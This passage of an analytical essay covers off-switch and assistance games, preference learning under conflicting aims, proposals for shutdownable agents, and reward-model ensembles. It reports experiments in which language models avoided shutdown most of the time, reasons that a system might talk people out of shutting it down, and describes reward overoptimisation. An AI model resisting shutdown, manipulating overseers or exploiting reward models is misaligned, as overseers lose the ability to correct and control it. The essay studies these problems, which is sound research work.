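A transitive ranking can still be misleading. Suppose one model scores 0.81, 0.81 and 0.20 on three measures, and another scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. Pairwise majority ranks the first model higher because it scores better on two of the three measures, even though it leads by only 0.01 on each of those and trails by 0.70 on the third. The result also depends on how many measures of each kind the designers include, since two similar measures of accuracy count as two votes. Pairwise majority therefore also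 weights the measures, but less openly than a weighted average does.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a more open arrangement, in which the designers fix the measures and a set of allowed weights, and users compare models under any weights they choose from that set. If the set contains only one list of weights, everyone gets the same ranking. If it contains every possible list, one model beats another under all of them only if it does at least as well on average on every measure. Between these extremes, users can narrow the weights to fit their needs, as the town council did with w.

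Such weights require cardinal scores, so someone has to turn human ratings into numbers first. If a user gives accuracy a weight above 0.82, model A ranks ahead of model B for any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 that never gives a higher rating a lower number. At lower weights, the choice can depend on the numbers assigned, so the user needs to decide how much better a 5 is than a 3.

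## What should an AI system do when it does not know how a person weighs competing aims?

People who compare AI models can set the weights themselves, but a model working for someone often has to choose without knowing that person's weights. Someone may ask an assistant to plan a holiday that is both cheap and restful, or to draft a letter that is both frank and kind, without saying how much of one they would give up for the other. The assistant can guess, ask, or leave things as they are.

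*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced a simple model in which a robot can bypass a person's oversight or let the person switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model to people whose aims conflict. The paper's main results are theorems about idealised agents, not measurements on trained systems.

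### Acting, deferring or doing nothing

In their *assistance game*, the person has a current option, the status quo, and the system has found a new one.

1. The person makes some choices between options, and the system observes them.
2. The system uses these choices to estimate the person's value model. Here a value model rates a whole option, including its uncertain consequences, so the system doesn't separate the person's beliefs from their values.
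3. The system acts on the new option, does nothing, or defers to the person.
4. If it defers, the person either allows the new option or switches the system off and keeps the status quo.

The system's payoff is the value of the result to the person. It has no aims of its own, so if it avoids oversight, the cause must be its estimate of the person.

Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 that the new option is better for the person by 1, and 0.3 that it is worse by 1. Acting has an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and doing nothing has a gain of 0. A person who never errs would allow the option only if it is better, so deferring has an expected gain of 0.7. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

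0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e.

Deferring is therefore best as long as the person errs less than 30% of the time. But if the system is certain that the new option is better by 1, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth only 1 − e, where e is the person's chance of error, so any chance of error makes deferring worse.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version, which they first published in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They model errors as random noise in the person's comparison of two values, so mistakes are common when the values are close and rare when they are far apart.

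| | System is certain of the person's values | System is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the better of the other two actions | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal, unless the two options are equally good | Deferring is optimal if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the errors |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already covered arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends only on five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically treated an irrational person as one who picks the worse option on purpose.

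A system does no harm by not asking about someone's values if it knows them. The danger is that it may be certain of them and wrong. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their result requires only that the system's estimate has no spread, whether or not it is accurate. They conclude that developers shouldn't use a model that predicts a person's values as single numbers, as an ordinary neural network does.

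They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a value model at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and calculated the system's best action using four estimation methods. The system never deferred when it used only a single best estimate. The other three methods kept a probability distribution over value models and led to similar decisions, even though some used much cruder approximations than others.

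The zero follows from the theorem, so it adds little evidence. The more useful finding is that a rough estimate of uncertainty does nearly as well as a more demanding one. But the system estimated the simulated people's value models using the same mathematical family that those models came from, an advantage that an assistant dealing with real people does not have.

Asking also takes a person's time. If deferring has even a slight drawback, a system that is certain what the person wants never defers, even to someone who never errs. In the example, an uncertain system should consult such a person as long as asking reduces the value of deferring by no more than 0.3, because deferring is worth 0.7 and acting without asking is worth 0.4. It seems right to take the drawbacks of asking into account, since an assistant that asked about every comma in a letter would be little help.

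The case for deferring is weaker when the person lacks information. Suppose an assistant proposes a new train route, and the traveller refuses because they don't know that their usual line is closed. Their reasoning is sound, but they have turned down a route they would want if they knew about the closure. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when the system and the person have different beliefs, as Garber and colleagues showed, but leave this problem to future research. An assistant can at least tell people what it knows before it asks them to decide.

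A system that defers to a person can still influence them through what it proposes. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rule under which the system proposes the option the person is most likely to accept. They call it "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, which benefit companies that charge by use. If the system is certain and the person never errs, this rule lets the system propose any improvement on the status quo, however small.

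### What forced choices teach a system

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually show people two answers and ask which is better. They use the replies to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. People usually have to pick one of the two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that this requirement makes a rational person look erratic.

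Suppose someone judges answers by thoroughness and clarity, with a value model for each. Two answers conflict if one value model ranks the first answer higher and the other ranks the second higher. If the person has to choose, they give thoroughness some weight w and clarity 1 − w, but the weight varies from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues assume that it follows a beta distribution with mean t and strength s, where a higher strength means less variation. If the first answer leads by d₁ on thoroughness and d₂ on clarity, the person picks it with a probability of approximately

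Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a mean weight of 0.5 and a strength of 25, τ is 0.1. If the first answer is 0.3 better on thoroughness and 0.2 worse on clarity, the calculation is as follows:

1. Its average lead is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.
2. The typical variation in that lead is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
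3. The probability of picking it is Φ(0.05/0.05) = Φ(1), or about 84%.

The person picks the first answer whenever w is above 0.4, which is one standard deviation below the mean. If they faced this choice twice, with a fresh weight each time, their two choices would differ about 27% of the time. If the first answer were instead 0.2 better on clarity, its lead would average 0.25, with a variation of only 0.01. The person would pick it practically every time, since no weight between 0 and 1 could reverse the choice.

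A system that assumes a single value model can explain contradictions in people's forced choices only as errors. By the earlier theorem, a system that is certain never defers to someone who makes errors. Forced choices could therefore lead a system to discount people's judgement when their aims conflict, even though these people reliably recognise an answer that is better for both aims.

This too is a theorem, and it depends on an assumption about how people choose, so it doesn't show how many contradictions in real preference data come from conflicting aims rather than tiredness or careless reading. Researchers could test this by repeating comparisons, for example ones where one answer is 0.05 better on both thoroughness and clarity. If changing weights cause the contradictions, people should always pick that answer. If ordinary noise causes them, and people make errors in 16% of comparisons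 with an average lead of 0.05, they should pick it only about 84% of the time, the same rate as when the two aims conflict.

### Keeping the value models separate

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't choose. In one of their examples, a person has two hidden value models. One option scores 9.47 under the first model and 3.05 under the second, while another scores 9.1 and 8.88. The person keeps both because each is better under one model, but rejects a third option that scores 7.25 and 1.79 because it is worse than the first under both. From 100 such choices, a system that looked for two value models recovered them, apart from transformations that leave the order of the options unchanged.

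That exception matters because error-free choices of this kind show only how each value model ranks the options. Whether to defer depends on how much the person could gain or lose, so the system has to get those amounts partly from its initial assumptions.

People may press a "can't choose" button for two different reasons. Sometimes they can't tell two answers apart because the answers are nearly equally good, which more time or a closer look might resolve. In other cases they see the difference clearly but have no settled way to weigh it. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish these cases in their theory, but a developer who collects such replies would need to ask a follow-up question to tell which case applies.

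With several value models, each action has a separate payoff under each model. Benavoli and colleagues say this restores the main result for a rational person, that no other action dominates deferring. Their claim is correct when the system is certain but can fail when it is uncertain.

Suppose a new option gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.2 on each of two objectives, independently. Acting has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on each. In the game, the person allows the option only if it is better on both objectives, which has a probability of 0.64. Deferring therefore has an expected gain of 0.64 on each objective, so acting dominates deferring.

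The proof wrongly treats the objectives separately. A single decision covers both, so the person cannot accept the gain on one and refuse the loss on the other. If the person instead gave the objectives equal weight and allowed every option with a net gain, deferring would be worth 0.72 on each objective and again be better than acting. The advantage of deferring therefore depends on the person being willing to make some trade-offs.

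Benavoli and colleagues also state that when the system is certain and the person makes errors, another action always dominates deferring. This is true if the new option is better on both objectives or worse on both. If the objectives conflict, deferring gives a mixture of the new option and the status quo, and neither beats the mixture on both objectives. But the mixture isn't best under either value model, so a rule like E-admissibility would still reject deferring.

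Scoring each objective separately often doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose the town has plan 3 and its assistant could switch to plan 4, which scores 0.4 higher on river health and 0.3 lower on supply. If the assistant defers to a council that refuses whenever the objectives conflict, the town keeps plan 3, as it would if the assistant did nothing. Neither plan dominates the other, so the theory doesn't select an action. Benavoli and colleagues say that the system then takes no action, but that means choosing the status quo, which nothing in their theory justifies preferring.

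The assistant would do better to show the council both plans and explain the trade-off between them. The council may still be unable to choose, but it will know there is a choice to make. If nobody can answer in time, the assistant needs a further rule for choosing among undominated options.

### Putting a shutdown instruction first

Some instructions shouldn't be open to trade-offs. The *shutdown problem* is to design a system that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause the shutdown instruction, and otherwise does its work competently.

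Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the assistance game in which each option also specifies whether the system shuts down. They require the system to follow the person's instruction. They also require that its ranking of tasks not depend on whether it shuts down, and that its ranking of shutting down against staying on not depend on the task. Under this second condition, an option's total value is the sum of a value for shutting down or staying on and a value for the task. They prove that such a sum can guarantee obedience only if the value for shutting down or staying on depends on the person's instruction, for instance by including a bonus for following it.

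The bonus for obeying has to be larger than anything the system could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 1, a bonus of 2 is enough when one task remains but too small when three remain, because disobeying could then be worth 3. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the system could no longer tell a good task result from a bad one, because infinity plus 0.9 is no more than infinity plus 0.2.

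Their solution is *lexical priority*, the kind of ordering Levi used for choosing in two steps. The system first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the tasks only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their paper's title refers to preferences like these, under which no amount of a lower aim outweighs the higher one.

The proof assumes that each option either complies or doesn't. In practice a system might miss an instruction or fail to carry it out. Suppose it has to decide how often to check for a shutdown instruction while it works:

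| Plan | Chance of obeying an instruction | Expected task value |
|---|---|---|
| Check every minute | 0.9990 | 0.9 |
| Check every second | 0.9991 | 0.1 |

If the system compares the chances of compliance first, it has to check every second, giving up most of its usefulness to become one part in 10,000 more reliable. Two plans rarely have exactly the same chance of compliance, so the tasks would hardly ever affect its choices.

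Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a rule against killing has this problem. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a system that gave the rule strict priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Such preparation helps manage the effects of a shutdown, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will comply.

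One fix is to treat every plan with at least a 0.999 chance of compliance as compliant and then compare the tasks. The system could then check every minute. But if it makes 1,000 independent decisions that each just meet this threshold, the chance that it complies every time is about 37%, so the threshold would have to apply to the whole period of operation.

Another fix is to return to a large finite bonus. With a bonus of 1,000, the extra 0.0001 chance of compliance is worth 0.1, which is less than the 0.8 of task value lost by pursuing it. However, a valuable enough task could then outweigh the instruction. A threshold for the whole period seems closer to what lexical priority is meant to achieve, although someone still has to choose its level.

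Their game also leaves out attempts to influence the instruction, because the person gives it before the system acts. A system with lexical priority would comply equally well with "carry on" and "shut down", so it would prefer the instruction that let it complete more tasks, which is "carry on". If it could affect what the person says, it would therefore have a reason to talk them out of shutting it down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that a system might accept a worse result now to be able to manipulate its shutdown later.

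*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that measured how thirteen trained language models respond to such instructions. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they were told that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, one of the three still avoided it 2% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues add that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's.

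Stating a priority in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. But Thorstad also reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to allow the shutdown. This suggests that unclear instructions caused at least part of the problem. He notes that none of the tasks involved significant harm, so the results are limited evidence of how models would behave when the stakes are high.

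### Removing the preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses incomplete preferences to remove an agent's reason to influence shutdown. He starts from a theorem about idealised agents, whose six conditions, as listed by Thorstad, include transitive preferences and no intrinsic concern about whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed tries to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference tries to get it pressed.

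Thornley proposes training systems to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. The system would rank different ways of spending an hour but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two.

A system can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose it can run for a short time and collect one coin, or run for a long time and collect either one or two. It can prefer the long run with two coins to the long run with one, while having no preference between either of them and the short run. If it were indifferent between the short run and each long run, it would also be indifferent between the two long runs, and would have no reason to collect the second coin.

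*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* explains why this could make a system both useful and safe to shut down. The system still tries to do well for however long it runs, but it has no reason to spend resources on changing how long that is. The objections about bad sequences of trades also apply to these preferences, and a policy for sequences of choices may answer them.

Benavoli and colleagues want a system to learn where a person's preferences are incomplete, whereas Thornley wants the system's own preferences to be incomplete, even if the person's are not. For example, an employer may care a lot whether the system finishes a job, but the system is deliberately designed to have no preference about it.

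His training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a grid and on language models. For the simple agents, *usefulness* is the number of coins collected divided by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and *neutrality* is how evenly the agent chooses between the lengths. These agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

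The researchers then gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

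These measurements on trained systems show partial success. After training, influencing shutdown was almost never the models' most likely choice, but they still had a substantial chance of choosing it. An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's theory would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and pressing a button gives a longer run with 100. A fully neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets 100. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss may be acceptable where a system could otherwise resist control, but the usefulness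 scores don't measure how large it is.

He also argues that the theorem leaves out what a system can learn from a request. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so a system that has the person's aims may prefer to stop. The assistance game relies on the same reasoning. Such a system could do its work without Thornley's restriction, but only if it really has those aims and interprets the request correctly. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the system's other aims are wrong.

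### Training on several reward models

Developers can represent some of the uncertainty about people's values by training several reward models instead of one. This may reduce *overoptimisation*, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so the predicted ratings of its answers rise while the answers get worse. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the reward models' ratings. The table applies them to two invented answers, each rated by three reward models.

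| | Ratings | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Answer 1 scores higher on the mean, and answer 2 scores higher under the other two rules. The worst-case rule is Gamma-maximin applied to reward models. In the last column, developers can multiply the variance by any number to set how much disagreement counts against an answer. In this example, answer 2 wins when the multiplier is above about 0.79.

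*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that such rules are limits or approximations of a single expression. In a standard version based on robust optimisation, an answer with ratings r has the combined rating

−(1/η) × log(average of e^(−ηr)).

This approaches the mean as η approaches zero, and the lowest rating as η grows without limit. For small η, it is roughly the mean minus η/2 times the variance. Choosing between the rules therefore mostly means choosing how cautious to be, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

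*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains the case for the worst-case rule. The lowest rating can't be too high if at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the answer. But the rule gives no protection if all the models make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which cautious rules substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the preference data contained errors.

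*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less benefit from combining reward models when developers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain. The methods of combining them performed similarly, and taking the mean was not significantly better than using only the latest reward model. Increasing the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters helped the mean and worst-case rules most. By the fourth round, both performed nearly as well as a single reward model trained on all the data. These results were measured on trained systems, but the reward models were tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger ones.

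The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward model's ratings are centered. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The answers' lowest ratings are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second answer wins. Adding 0.5 to both of the first model's ratings leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lowest ratings become 0.7 and 0.3, and the first answer wins. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) corrects for such shifts by subtracting each model's average over recorded answers to the same prompt before taking the minimum, but this doesn't remove differences in scale.

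Disagreement between reward models may not reflect a conflict between a person's aims. If developers train all the models on forced choices, each one estimates a single overall rating that combines aims such as thoroughness and clarity at some average weight. With enough data, the models could agree closely on that rating even though users weigh the aims differently. To find out when an answer trades one aim for another, developers would need a separate reward model for each aim. They could then train an assistant to discard any answer that is worse than another on every aim, and to ask the user when the remaining answers differ in a way that matters.
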